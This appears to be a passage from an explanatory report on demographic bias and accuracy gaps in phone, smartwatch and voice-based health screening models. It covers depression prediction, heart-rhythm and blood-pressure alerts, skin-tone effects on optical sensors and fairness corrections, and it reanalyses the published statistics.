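Adler and colleagues suggest two reasons why moving around more might go with depression in poorer groups. A poor or disabled person may travel to deal with the bureaucracy of government payments, which is stressful. Much of the data also comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, when travel by a low-paid essential worker could mean going to a job with a risk of infection. Both explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test either. The reversal may have since disappeared if the pandemic explains most of it.

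### How far to trust the group differences

A model with an AUC of 0.55 is too weak to use as a screen. A more accurate model might distribute its errors differently, so the audit is better evidence of why such models fail than of whom a working product would harm.

The study's confidence intervals are also too narrow for judging how the model would do on new people. Adler and colleagues divided the same 650 participants into training and test sets in 100 different ways, and the intervals show how much the results varied between these divisions, not how much they would change with another 650 people. The within-group AUC for uninsured people was 0.45, with a published interval of 0.41 to 0.51, but only 43 participants were uninsured. If about half of them were depressed and each person counts once, a standard formula gives an interval of roughly 0.28 to 0.62. Six samples per person add some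 information, so the right interval is probably somewhere between the two. On these data, the model may well have worked equally badly for uninsured people and everyone else.

The comparisons between groups involve more people and are more reliable. The same rough calculation for healthy unemployed people gives an interval of about 0.29 to 0.47, entirely below chance. But after adjustment for the other attributes, healthy unemployed people scored only about 0.03 higher than healthy employed people on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a small gap can still change many rankings, probably because the model gave most people similar scores.

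The reversals also need some caution, because more than 30 behaviours and 24 groups give over 700 coefficients, and a few dozen would appear significant by chance. The result for morning phone use among older people is fragile, since it depends on 22 participants and has an interval of 0.07 to 1.12. The mobility results are more convincing because several measures of movement reversed in the same direction among disabled, poor and uninsured people, though these groups probably overlap.

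Adler and colleagues also left out 288 of the 938 participants, who had not answered the questionnaire in all six reporting periods. They did this to separate group differences from the effects of missing answers, but people who stop answering are unlikely to be typical. In *The Digital Mental Health Study assessed feasibility of large-scale digital sensing*, Douglas, Congdon and colleagues (2026) followed 4,539 people for a year. About 80% of those who began without symptoms finished the study, compared with 62% of those with severe depression. Completion was 65% among people aged 18 to 25 and 90% among those over 65. A real screen would have to deal with people who drop out, and the audit can't show how well it would do so.

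Adler and colleagues have not made the phone data public, because location records could identify participants even without their names. Other researchers therefore can't easily recheck the results or test them for bias.

### Larger samples

Many recent studies are too small to test for group differences. *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models*, for example, used about 7.5 million screenshots from only 70 people. It cites the mobility reversals as a reason for concern and states that its sample was far too small to test for anything similar.

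In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data*, Kim, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents to search phone and Fitbit data for behaviours associated with scores on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire. The data covered 7,497 American adults for about four weeks each. Eight background facts that a short form could collect, including age, gender, education, disability and financial status, explained 18.8% of the variation in scores. Adding the five best sensor measures raised this to 22.8%, a gain about a fifth as large as the share the background facts explained.

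Kim and colleagues also provide some evidence that behaviours can have a stable relationship with depression. Their system kept a behaviour only if its relationship with depression ran in the same direction for both sexes and across age decades. The best was night-to-night variation in sleep duration, with a correlation of 0.25. But the PHQ-8 asks about sleep, so part of that correlation may come from measuring the same symptom twice. The check also didn't cover income, insurance or employment, where Adler and colleagues found most of their published reversals. People over 70 made up only 3.5% of the sample.

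Phone use seems to be a weak signal. *Smartphone use in a large US adult population* (Winbush, McDuff et al., 2025) analysed a quarter of a million days of measured use from more than 10,000 adults and found little evidence of a strong link with well-being in either direction.

The study by Douglas and colleagues, a collaboration between the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Apple, may eventually provide a better test. The researchers recruited by age, sex, race and severity of symptoms. Of the participants, 43% were men, 15% were Black and 27% were Asian. The researchers have so far published results on recruitment and symptoms but no predictions. They did not try to recruit people from a range of economic backgrounds, and everyone came from the populations served by UCLA and its health system. The sample could therefore be poorly suited to checking whether movement means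 something different for people without work or insurance, even though it is diverse by race and age.

### Comparing people with their own past

Screening tools can compare each person with their own earlier data, since the same behaviour can mean different things in different people's lives. A low step count is then a warning sign only for someone who usually walks more. This accounts for differences in how much people usually do something, but the same change could still mean different things. A bus driver who starts spending more time at home may be depressed or may be on holiday.

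Adler and colleagues raised the AUC from 0.55 to 0.68 by personalising their model, but repeating each participant's first questionnaire result as the prediction for every later period gave an AUC above 0.80. The phone data in this experiment therefore did worse than the first questionnaire alone, and a personalised model usually needs at least one questionnaire from the user anyway.

*Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, a one-year study published in August 2026, was designed to compare predictions from phone and watch data with a simple personal baseline. The data improved on the baseline for some participants but not for others, and the study concludes that a universal profile of depression in sensor data is unlikely to help. Adler and colleagues recommend a middle course of building models for particular populations. *PULSE* cites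 research on students' moods in several countries, which found that predictions were weak for the whole population but could be much stronger with models personalised within a country.

Comparing each person with their own usual behaviour may not remove group differences. *Physical Activity Trajectories Preceding Incident Major Depressive Disorder Diagnosis* (2026) found that people became less active than usual in the year before a depression diagnosis, but the pattern varied between demographic groups.

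### Attempts to correct the errors

Park, Arunachalam and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Mobile Phone–Based Mental Health Assessment Algorithms*, tested a way to reduce the accuracy gap between men and women in a model that used ten weeks of call logs from 34 men and 21 women. The model predicted whether a person's score on a mental health questionnaire was in the upper or lower half of the sample, and it was right for 87.2% of the men and 71.3% of the women. The researchers then adjusted the data so that each value depended on the person's rank within their own sex. For example, a woman who made more calls than 80% of the women was treated the same as a man who made more calls than 80% of the men. This reduced the gap from 15.9 percentage points to 1.7.

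Most of that reduction came from men's accuracy falling by 8.7 points, while women's rose by 5.5. In a sample this small, those changes correspond to about three men and one woman. Park and colleagues report very low p-values, but these come from running the models 100 times on the same 55 people, so they have the same weakness as the intervals in the larger audit.

The error rates in Park and colleagues' study are easy to misread because a "positive" result means good mental health. A false positive is therefore someone with poor mental health whom the model classes as having good mental health, which a depression screen would count as a missed case. The false-positive rates of men and women originally differed by 33 points, and the correction reduced the gap to 6. The original model also gave women the "good mental health" label about two-thirds as often as men. Park and colleagues count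 this as bias against women, though in a screening programme the less favourable label might lead to an offer of help.

The correction, which ranks people within their own sex, requires each person's sex as an input, so it is incompatible with a group-blind model. It also addresses only differences in the amount of a behaviour. If calling friends were associated with good mental health in one sex and poor mental health in the other, the correction would not remove that difference.

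Correcting an algorithm for one group can create errors for another. *Illuminating the Unseen* (Zhang, Das Swain and colleagues, 2024) examined eight published depression-detection algorithms using phone and Fitbit data from about 500 students at one American university, collected each spring from 2018 to 2021. Six of the algorithms had balanced accuracies (the average of the shares of depressed and healthy people they classified correctly) between 0.50 and 0.61, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The other two ranged from 0.67 to 0.83. All eight showed statistically significant differences between groups, and the more accurate ones tended to show fewer. The main results give significance tests but not the size of the differences, so it is hard to say how much they would matter to students.

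The researchers chose one of the two better algorithms, which had missed depression at different rates in first-generation college students and in others. They gave it each student's first-generation status as an extra input. The gap disappeared, but fairness by gender and sexual orientation got worse. A team that checked only first-generation status would have missed this. Zhang and colleagues cite a review in which only 5% of sensing studies from 2018 to 2022 looked for algorithmic harm to particular groups.

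The most direct test of removing the group attribute comes from outside phone research. *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction* (Dang, Cascarano and colleagues, 2022) used questionnaires and health data from four populations: 911 young Americans from a study of child maltreatment, 4,184 students in Nice, 36,259 participants in an American health survey and 461,033 in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Before any correction, the models found a larger share of depressed women than of depressed men. This gap in sensitivity was 41 percentage points in the maltreatment study, 17 in the American survey and 11 in UK Biobank, but was not statistically significant among the French students. In the American survey, sensitivity was also 25 points higher for people with low incomes than for those with high incomes. The phone model erred in the same direction,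 ranking depressed men and depressed people with high incomes too low.

Dang and colleagues compared five corrections.

| Correction | What it does | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Deletes the group attribute before training | Partly reduces the gap, often with some loss of accuracy |
| Reweighing | Gives more weight to cases that are rare in their group, such as depressed men | Much smaller gap, accuracy mostly kept |
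| Disparate impact remover | Adjusts the other variables to have the same distribution in every group | Much smaller gap, accuracy mostly kept |
| Calibrated equalised odds | Changes the scores to even out the rates of missed cases | Smaller gap, usually less accurate |
| Group thresholds | Sets a separate cut-off for groups whose cases the model misses | Much smaller gap, accuracy mostly kept, more false alarms in those groups |

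Suppression, which is the same as group-blind modelling, only partly equalised sensitivity. The researchers conclude that the remaining variables also contain some of the bias. This agrees with the phone study, in which a model without income data still ranked poor people too high.

Reweighing keeps the group labels and uses them during training. If 10% of all participants are depressed but only 5% of the men are, each depressed man counts twice. In the American survey, this reduced the income gap from 25 points to 9. In the maltreatment study, none of the five methods worked well for sex, and every correction substantially reduced accuracy. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the small sample of 911 people, though the phone audit had even fewer.

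One proposal for primary care is to use a separate screening threshold for each group, because a doctor can correct a false alarm at the next appointment, but a patient the screen misses may get no treatment.

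## Detecting illness from smartwatch data

A smartwatch can record heart rate, movement and sleep for years with almost no effort from its wearer, so it collects data even from people who never search for symptoms online or fill in a questionnaire. Apple and Fitbit already use these recordings to warn customers about possible heart problems, and researchers are testing whether the same data can reveal dozens of other conditions.

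### How Apple's model summarises a week

*Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained at Apple on recordings from 161,855 American volunteers in the Apple Heart and Movement Study. This study is separate from My Heart Counts but has a similar skew. About 62% of the volunteers are men, 79% are White and 5.7% are Black, and their average age is 41.

The model uses 27 measures that Apple's software calculates from the sensor signals, including steps, resting heart rate, walking speed, calories burned and an estimate of aerobic fitness. For each of the 168 hours in a week, it receives the 27 values and 27 markers that show which values are missing. The researchers filled each gap with the average for all participants. A neural network then turns the week's data into an embedding of 256 numbers.

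This stage of training needed no medical labels. The researchers took two weeks of data from the same person, deleted some of the hours at random, and trained the network to give the two weeks similar embeddings and to give other people's weeks different ones. The network therefore learns whatever stays the same within a person and varies between people, and sex and age fit that description. The researchers also compared nine designs by how accurately the embeddings predicted age, and developed the best one further. They chose this test because age predicts many illnesses, but the test favours embeddings that reveal age.

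Apple's researchers fitted a simple linear model to the embeddings for each of 57 prediction tasks: age, sex, 47 questionnaire answers about illnesses, medicines and smoking, and eight states that change over time, such as pregnancy, respiratory infection and sleep quality. The baseline used only the person's age, sex and body mass index, plus the mean and standard deviation of each measure over the week. Apple's model beat the baseline on 39 of the 47 questionnaire tasks, but typically by only 0.017 in AUC. The gain was much larger for respiratory infection, where the AUC rose from 0.632 to 0.749.

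### Accuracy by group

The paper's appendix gives results by race, sex and age for five of the tasks. The table shows the AUC for two of these tasks, with 95% confidence intervals for Apple's model.

| | Infection, baseline | Infection, Apple's model | Pregnancy, Apple's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.628 | 0.749 (0.743–0.756) | 0.879 (0.870–0.887) |
| Asian | 0.567 | 0.766 (0.743–0.790) | 0.566 (0.506–0.628) |
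| Hispanic | 0.572 | 0.677 (0.658–0.696) | 0.716 (0.683–0.753) |
| Black | 0.629 | 0.645 (0.616–0.675) | 0.764 (0.690–0.819) |

For infection, the baseline was equally weak for White and Black participants. Apple's model raised the AUC by 0.12 for White participants but by less than 0.02 for Black participants, so the gap appeared only with the better model. A shortage of Black volunteers can't be the whole explanation, because Asian volunteers were almost as scarce (7.1%) and the AUC for them was the highest of the four groups. Participants reported their own infections in monthly or quarterly questionnaires, and some groups may have reported less reliably, which could have contributed to the gap. Erturk and colleagues say that most of the models generally performed well across groups, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

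The published intervals are probably too narrow. A standard formula reproduces the interval for Black participants if each of the roughly 290 weeks counted as infected in their test data is treated as a separate case. But one infection covers about five weeks, from the week before the participant reported it to four weeks after. There may have been only 60 to 80 separate infections, which would widen the interval to roughly 0.58 to 0.71. The whole of that wider interval is still below the figure for White participants, so the gap is probably real.

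The pregnancy results are much weaker evidence, because the data include too few pregnant Black and Asian participants to show how well the model detects pregnancy in either group. Only 385 participants had a pregnancy in the data, and about 77 of them were in the test set. They contributed about 1,900 weeks that counted as pregnant, or roughly 25 each. Black participants contributed about 50 of these weeks and Asian participants about 120. At that rate, the AUC of 0.764 for Black participants may depend on two or three women, and the 0.566 for Asian participants on about five.

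Heart failure was hardest to detect in the youngest participants. The AUC was 0.618 for those aged 33 or under, 0.763 for those aged 34 to 46 and 0.815 for older participants. Only about 29 people in the youngest group had heart failure, and the interval for that group's AUC runs from 0.519 to 0.715. A different Apple model, which works on raw pulse signals, reached 0.751 in the same group. Erturk and colleagues think the behaviour model probably relies on demographic information in the embedding. A model that relies on age can do well in a sample of mixed ages by ranking old people above young ones, but it loses that advantage when everyone is about the same age.

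The model's AUC for heart failure was 0.858 for everyone, but 0.830 for men and 0.802 for women. The group results don't fit well with the overall one, because heart failure was about equally common in men and women. The overall and group figures may come from different versions of the model, so it is safer to compare the groups only with each other.

No group had the lowest AUC on every task. The model detected infections better in men than in women (AUC 0.759 against 0.725), but smoking better in women (0.841 against 0.802). The appendix reports only the AUC within each group, which can hide differences between groups in how often the model misses cases, as in the step-count example.

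### What nameless watch data reveal

Apple's disease models received the embeddings without any separate information about sex, age or race, but the embeddings revealed sex almost perfectly and age to within a few years.

| Data used | AUC for sex | Average error in age |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly means and standard deviations | 0.931 | 7.9 years |
| Apple's behaviour model | 0.999 | 3.7 years |
| Apple's pulse-signal model | 0.997 | 2.9 years |
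| Both models together | 0.999 | 2.5 years |

Even the weekly means and standard deviations, which anyone could calculate in a spreadsheet, were enough to tell the man from the woman in 93% of randomly chosen male-female pairs.

Erturk and colleagues warn that some of the 27 measures come from formulas that use a person's age and sex. They don't say which ones, but estimates of calories burned at rest normally depend on both. The behaviour model's results may therefore overstate how much people reveal through their movements alone. The pulse-signal model is better evidence on this point, because it works directly on the optical signal and did about as well.

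These formulas make it harder to build a group-blind model. An engineer can delete the sex column and still leave in a calorie estimate that the watch's software calculated using the wearer's sex. Removing every such measure would not be enough, because a model could still infer a lot about the wearer from the pulse signal.

The heart failure results suggest that the disease model used the information about age in the embedding, which a model doesn't always do. Using age to predict heart failure is medically reasonable, since older people have the condition more often. But a young person with heart failure could get a low score as a result, and leaving age out of the inputs doesn't prevent this.

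Erturk and colleagues did not report whether the embeddings also reveal race. They suggest that inferring basic characteristics could be useful in health apps because users would have less to enter. It also means that users who choose to leave the sex and age fields blank hide very little from the company that holds their data.

### Lower activity predictions for people with health problems

Sex and age can also influence predictions about behaviour. Yfantidou and colleagues say their group-blind step-prediction network failed because walking patterns reveal a person's sex, age and weight. They had step data from 4,920 My Heart Counts participants, about a tenth of those enrolled.

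Their main measure was the *disparate impact ratio*, the share of a minority group that the network predicts to be highly active, divided by the corresponding share of the majority. For example, if the network predicts high activity for 24% of people with diabetes and 40% of people without it, the ratio is 0.6. A ratio of 1 means the shares are equal. The researchers mention 0.8 to 1.25 as a commonly accepted range, but note that not everyone accepts it. The range comes from American guidelines on fair hiring.

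They calculated the ratio for the recorded steps as well as for the predictions. People with diabetes or joint problems had recorded fewer highly active days, and the network largely reproduced that difference. The ratio for women's recorded activity was on the borderline of the accepted range. People with high blood pressure had been about as active as everyone else, but the network's predictions still differed between the two groups, which is the clearest sign of an error by the model.

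Overall, women and people with diabetes, joint problems or high blood pressure fared worst. The gap was usually wider for people in two minority groups, and widest for people with diabetes who also had a heart condition or were at least 65. These combined groups must have been small, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

The researchers also made a second test set in which every group was equally active, and the same network looked less biased on it than on the original data. A company could therefore get a reassuring result by testing on artificially balanced data, even if its real users differ in how active they are.

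A screen might use predicted step counts to decide whether someone's activity has fallen unusually low, although predicting steps does not itself diagnose illness. If the predictions are too low for people with high blood pressure, a real decline in their activity could look normal.

### Errors in the optical sensor

Most smartwatches measure the pulse with *photoplethysmography* (PPG). A lamp shines green light into the skin, and a detector measures how much comes back. Blood absorbs green light, so the reflection weakens slightly with each heartbeat. *Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors* (Bent, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) lists three main sources of error: differences in skin, movement, and "signal crossover", in which the sensor picks up a repeated motion, such as the swing of an arm, instead of the pulse.

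Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, and tattoo ink both absorb green light before it reaches the watch's detector. Red light passes through melanin more easily but gives less accurate readings during movement, according to *The Importance of Data Quality Control in Using Fitbit Device Data*. *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones* reports that heart rate errors seem larger in people with darker skin or a higher body mass.

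Two small experiments from 2025 reached different conclusions about skin colour. *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones* (Hung, Serwa and colleagues, 2025) compared a Fitbit with a chest strap in 25 young adults on an exercise bike. At rest, the Fitbit was off by two or three beats a minute in every skin-tone group. During hard exercise, the average error was 3.5 beats a minute for people with light skin, 14.9 for those with medium skin and 16.5 for those with dark skin.

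All eight people with light skin were women, compared with three of the nine with dark skin, and the dark-skinned group was also heavier on average. The 16.5 beats come from only 26 readings, which varied widely. The result is a good reason to test the device on more people, but it doesn't establish that skin colour caused the whole difference.

Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, measured skin colour with an instrument instead of judging it by eye. They tested three devices on 28 people and found no link between pigmentation and heart-rate error for the Apple Watch or the Garmin. Pigmentation affected the error of the third device, an armband for monitoring workers, by about one beat a minute.

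However, they removed extreme readings before this analysis. People with dark skin made up 36% of the participants but had 61% of the Apple Watch's extreme readings, and half of its missing readings that were not due to recording errors. Extreme readings were only 1% of the Apple data, so the watch worked well most of the time. But the finding that accuracy didn't depend on skin colour comes from data that excludes the readings where a difference was most visible.

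Large datasets could help to settle whether skin colour affects smartwatch readings if they recorded it. All of Us, a large American health research programme, collects participants' Fitbit data but not their skin colour or tattoos, so researchers can't use it to check the effect of either.

Errors during exercise probably matter less for Apple's health alerts, which use readings from people at rest. They could matter more for the behaviour model, whose inputs include heart rate while walking and a fitness estimate from outdoor workouts. Erturk and colleagues did not report results by skin colour, so it is unknown how much, if at all, the sensor contributed to the model's weaker results for Black participants.

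### Irregular-heartbeat alerts

Watches from Apple and Fitbit can warn wearers of possible atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The software checks for uneven gaps between heartbeats. According to *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches*, the Apple system sent an alert when at least five of six consecutive one-minute readings within 48 hours were irregular, while Fitbit's required at least 30 minutes of irregular rhythm.

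In the Apple Heart Study, 419,297 people used the alert for about four months, and 0.52% received one. Among people aged 65 or over, the figure was 3.2%. In Fitbit's study, which was of a similar size, 1% of all participants and 3.6% of those aged 65 or over received an alert. Atrial fibrillation becomes more common with age, so a large difference between age groups is expected even if the sensor works equally well for everyone.

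When people received an alert, the study sent them a patch that records the heart's electrical activity for up to a week. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* reports that only 450 people returned a usable patch, and 34% of these patches showed atrial fibrillation. The other alerts may still have been correct, because atrial fibrillation can come and go, and the patch arrived by post some time after the alert. When an alert occurred while someone was wearing the patch, the patch confirmed atrial fibrillation 84% of the time.

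Neither of these large studies could count the cases that the watch missed, because only people who received an alert got a patch. A smaller test did measure sensitivity, which Apple gives as 88.6%. According to the regulatory summary published by Innolitics, a medical software consultancy, this means the watch detected 124 of 140 people with atrial fibrillation. With so few cases, a breakdown by race would have been very imprecise. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* concludes that the sensitivity of such watches in different populations is unknown.

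A related Apple feature estimates how much of the time people are in atrial fibrillation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, states that the feature's accuracy was similar across sex, race, ethnicity, age and skin tone. This is reassuring about the sensor, but the alert has a different purpose and threshold, so its error rates could still vary between groups.

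### High-blood-pressure alerts

In September 2025 the FDA cleared an Apple Watch feature that warns people who may have undiagnosed high blood pressure. The watch can't measure blood pressure directly. According to Apple's validation paper (2025), the watch takes a one-minute pulse reading about every two hours and uses only those taken while the wearer is awake and sitting still. A neural network extracts features from each reading, and a linear model turns them into a risk score. After 30 days, the software averages the scores and sends an alert if the average is above a threshold.

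Apple tested the feature on people with no previous diagnosis of hypertension, who also measured their blood pressure at home with a cuff. Of 1,863 participants with enough data, 585 had hypertension. The watch alerted 241 of them, a sensitivity of 41.2%. It also alerted 99 of the 1,278 people without hypertension, a false-positive rate of 7.7%. Sensitivity was 53.7% for more severe hypertension and 29.6% for the milder stage.

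The false-positive rate rises with longer use. In a two-year study with six separate 30-day periods, about 14% of people without hypertension received at least one alert, most of them in the first month (FDA, 2025).

The FDA's summary also compares results between groups. In the table, a sensitivity ratio below 1 means the watch found a smaller share of hypertension cases in the group named first than in the second. Specificity is the share of healthy people who receive no alert, so a specificity ratio above 1 means a lower rate of false alarms in the first group.

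| Groups compared | Sensitivity ratio | Specificity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 and 60 or over | 0.69 (0.55–0.85) | 1.09 (1.04–1.15) |
| BMI of 30 or less and over 30 | 0.67 (0.55–0.81) | 1.06 (1.02–1.11) |
| Women and men | 0.93 (0.77–1.12) | 0.97 (0.93–1.03) |
| Hispanic and non-Hispanic | 1.41 (1.07–1.88) | 1.02 (0.97–1.06) |
| Non-Black and Black | 1.20 (0.93–1.54) | 0.97 (0.93–1.00) |
| Non-Asian and Asian | 1.42 (0.86–2.35) | 1.00 (0.97–1.04) |
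| Lighter skin and the two darkest skin types | 1.11 (0.84–1.47) | 0.98 (0.93–1.02) |

The clearest differences are by age and weight. Among people under 60, the watch found about 30% fewer of the cases than it did among older people, but it also raised fewer false alarms. Both differences would arise if the model gave older people higher scores whether or not they were ill. Apple suggests that older and heavier people may have more advanced disease or blood vessels that put them at higher risk. The model may also detect age itself, since Apple's other pulse model could estimate it to within three years. A lower threshold for people under 60 would find more of their cases but also raise more false alarms.

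The summary reports no clinically meaningful difference by sex, race or skin tone, but the study was too small to tell for race and skin tone. About 200 of the participants were Asian, and perhaps 60 or fewer of them had hypertension. The estimated sensitivity was about 30% lower for Asian participants than for the rest, but the uncertainty interval ranges from less than half the others' sensitivity to slightly above it. The watch detected hypertension more often in Hispanic participants who had it than in others who did. This difference was statistically significant, but the summary doesn't discuss it.

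The ratios are also adjusted for age, sex, BMI, race and blood pressure, so they estimate how the watch would perform if the groups were otherwise alike. This helps separate the effects of skin colour from those of age and weight. But Asian participants were on average eight years younger than the others and had a lower BMI, and the watch finds fewer cases in younger or leaner people. An Asian user with undetected hypertension may therefore be more likely to go without an alert than the adjusted figures imply.

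Another concern is that people with the two darkest skin types made up 15.1% of those who enrolled but only 12.2% of those whose results Apple analysed. This implies that Apple excluded about a third of them, compared with about 14% of the other participants. Apple excluded people for too little watch data, too few cuff readings or serious departures from the study's rules, but it doesn't break these reasons down by skin type. The sensor may have failed more often on dark skin, but other explanations are possible. The table also seems to contain an error, because its percentages imply that 961 women enrolled but 1,015 were in the analysis.

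Japan's medical-device regulator approved the feature in November 2025. PMDA's *Review Summary* (2026) reports almost the same results and gives the study's targets as an overall sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 90%. Apple did not plan to formally test for differences between groups, so the feature could meet its main targets even if it worked much worse for some users than for others.

### What an alert means at different ages

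Even if the watch were equally accurate for everyone, an alert would be more likely to be correct in some groups than in others, because undiagnosed hypertension is more common in some groups. Jordana Cohen and colleagues estimated the difference in a 2026 research letter in *JAMA*. ConsultantLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance* reports that Cohen's team used survey data on 3,983 people, who represented 127 million American adults eligible for the alerts.

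The estimates below use Apple's overall sensitivity and false-positive rate for every group. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* gives the resulting likelihood ratios as 5.35 for an alert and 0.64 for no alert. Multiplying a person's odds of having hypertension by the appropriate ratio gives the new odds. For people aged 60 and over, for example, the chance of hypertension before any result is 45%, or odds of 0.82 to 1. An alert raises the odds to 4.4 to 1, or a chance of 81%.

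The percentages in the table come from the University of Utah's *Can smartwatches guard against hypertension?*, and the counts come from applying Apple's error rates to 1,000 people in each group.

| Group | People with hypertension | Alerted | Missed | False alarms | Chance of hypertension after an alert | Chance after no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 140 | 58 | 82 | 66 | 47% | 10% |
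| 60 or over | 450 | 185 | 265 | 42 | 81% | 34% |
| Hispanic | 240 | 99 | 141 | 59 | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 360 | 148 | 212 | 49 | 75% | 26% |

More than half of the alerts sent to people under 30 would be false, while about four in five of those sent to people aged 60 or over would be correct. Receiving no alert is much less reassuring for older people, because a third of those who receive none would still have hypertension. Among Black adults who receive no alert, about one in four would have hypertension, compared with one in six Hispanic adults.

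The calculation assumes that the sensor performs equally well in every group, so these differences come entirely from how common undiagnosed hypertension is in each group. Adam Bress, the letter's senior author, attributes that variation largely to social conditions that affect health. Removing race from the watch data would not change the table.

Among real users, both the prevalence of hypertension and the accuracy of the alerts differ by age. The Independent's *Warning issued over Apple Watch blood pressure alert* reports that Cohen and colleagues list their reliance on Apple's accuracy figures as a limitation. The FDA's age ratios allow a rough correction. If about three in ten participants with hypertension and a slightly smaller share of the others were 60 or over, sensitivity in that age group was about 53% and specificity about 86%. The chance of hypertension would then be about 76%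 instead of 81% after an alert, and about 31% instead of 34% after no alert. At this age, the prevalence of hypertension affects these chances far more than the measured difference in accuracy does.

The researchers worry most that people who receive no alert will skip an ordinary blood pressure test. American guidelines recommend a test every year for people over 40, and every three to five years for younger adults without other risk factors. Apple tells users during set-up that the watch will not alert everyone with hypertension, but the 34% figure applies only to older users, and users can't work out their own remaining risk from a general warning.

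The current alert is group-blind because its model receives only pulse signals. The FDA's clearance allows Apple to add demographic information as an input without a new application if tests show that the revised version performs no worse than the original.

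## Screening from voice and cough recordings

A listener can often guess a speaker's sex and rough age within seconds from a voice recording, even though the recording has no field for sex, age or race. Screening software works from the same sound. Some systems require a special recording, such as a cough into a phone, while others use ordinary speech. For example, *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages* tested a depression screen on Brazilians' voice messages.

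### How illness and group change a voice

Many systems start by measuring a few properties of the sound. *Pitch* depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate. *Jitter* is the small variation in that speed from one vibration to the next, and *shimmer* is the same kind of variation in loudness. *Formants* are the frequencies at which the throat and mouth resonate. Other systems use a *spectrogram*, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time, or use a neural network to turn the recording into an embedding.

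People with depression tend to speak more quietly and slowly, with longer pauses and a flatter pitch. Anxiety often raises the pitch and makes it less steady, although one experiment found that women's pitch fell when they read to an audience. A respiratory infection can cause a cough or a blocked nose, and a microphone can pick up both.

In *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*, Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari (2024) review evidence that the same measurements vary between healthy people. Men usually have larger vocal folds and longer vocal tracts than women, and some men also lower their natural pitch to fit a stereotype. One study found a lower average pitch in Black American women than in White women. Another found more jitter in bilingual English-Spanish men than in men who spoke only English, but less in bilingual women. A program that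 treats jitter as a sign of anxiety could therefore wrongly classify a bilingual man as anxious.

Noise and poor microphones can also distort fine measurements such as jitter. If poorer people tend to own cheaper phones, recording quality will vary with income.

### Estimating anxiety from 30 speakers

Yang and colleagues first tested for bias in 229 recordings of speeches by 30 native English speakers, who rated their own anxiety. A linear model estimated each rating from pitch, loudness, jitter and shimmer. The researchers tested the model on each speaker after training it on the other 29.

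| Group | Speakers | Average anxiety reported | Average anxiety estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 3 | 41.6 | 50.1 |
| Black men | 3 | 44.3 | 51.3 |
| White women | 9 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| White men | 6 | 51.8 | 51.9 |
| Hispanic women | 2 | 54.7 | 51.8 |
| Hispanic men | 7 | 56.8 | 51.8 |

The model overestimated Black speakers' anxiety by seven or eight points and underestimated Hispanic speakers' by three to five, because it gave every group nearly the same score. It had learned very little, so its scores were roughly accurate only for White speakers, whose anxiety was close to the overall average.

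Women spoke nine to eleven semitones higher than men of the same race. Black men spoke about two semitones lower than White men and had more jitter and shimmer, yet they reported less anxiety. But these differences in voice don't explain the errors in the table, since the model's estimates for Black and White men were almost identical.

The sample is far too small to show how Black or Hispanic speakers in general would fare. The significance tests also treat the 21 recordings from three Black women as 21 independent cases. The published relative errors are highest for Black speakers (0.090, against 0.074 for Hispanic and 0.065 for White speakers), but they are too small to be consistent with the averages in the table, so the averages are a better guide.

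### Pitch as a sign of depression

The second test used DAIC-WOZ, a well-known set of interviews in which people talk to an on-screen character that a researcher controls from another room. Yang and colleagues analysed interviews with 44 women and 63 men. Seventeen of the women (39%) and 14 of the men (22%) were depressed according to their answers to the PHQ-8, the depression questionnaire used in the phone study.

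Bailey and Plumbley (2020) had already warned about this imbalance in *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*. If women in the training data are depressed more often, a model can improve its score by recognising women. Bailey and Plumbley rebuilt an earlier spectrogram-based model. Its *F1 score* for depression, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was 0.62 in women but only 0.28 in men. When they retrained the model on equal numbers of depressed and healthy people of each sex, its overall F1 score fell by 14%, from 0.627 to 0.539.

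Balancing the data meant discarding nearly half of it, which could have caused some of the fall in the spectrogram model's score. Versions that worked from the raw sound wave lost the same data, but their scores changed by between −5% and +3%. This suggests that the spectrogram model had relied partly on speakers' sex. The evidence is weak because the 35 people in the test included only seven depressed women and five depressed men.

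To find the features responsible, Yang and colleagues calculated 88 measurements for each utterance and ranked them by how closely they followed the depression scores. Of the top 20, 11 also differed significantly between men and women. The top five were four measures of pitch and one of a formant, and all five were among the 20 that best separated the sexes. Since the ranking pooled men and women, pitch may have come first largely because it distinguishes women from men.

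With all 88 features, the model had a balanced accuracy of 53% for women and 50% for men, little better than guessing. It treated the sexes alike because it flagged almost nobody, only one woman and one man. Yang and colleagues describe this version as free of bias but useless.

They tried two corrections:

| Correction | Balanced accuracy, women | Balanced accuracy, men | Gap in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
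| Delete the features that best reveal sex | Slightly above guessing, usually better than for men | Slightly above guessing | Varied, but the model still flagged hardly anyone |
| Delete the five most revealing features, then apply adversarial training | 65.7% | 58.5% | 12.5 points |
| Keep the ten features most related to depression, then apply adversarial training | 65.4% | 63.0% | 2.4 points |

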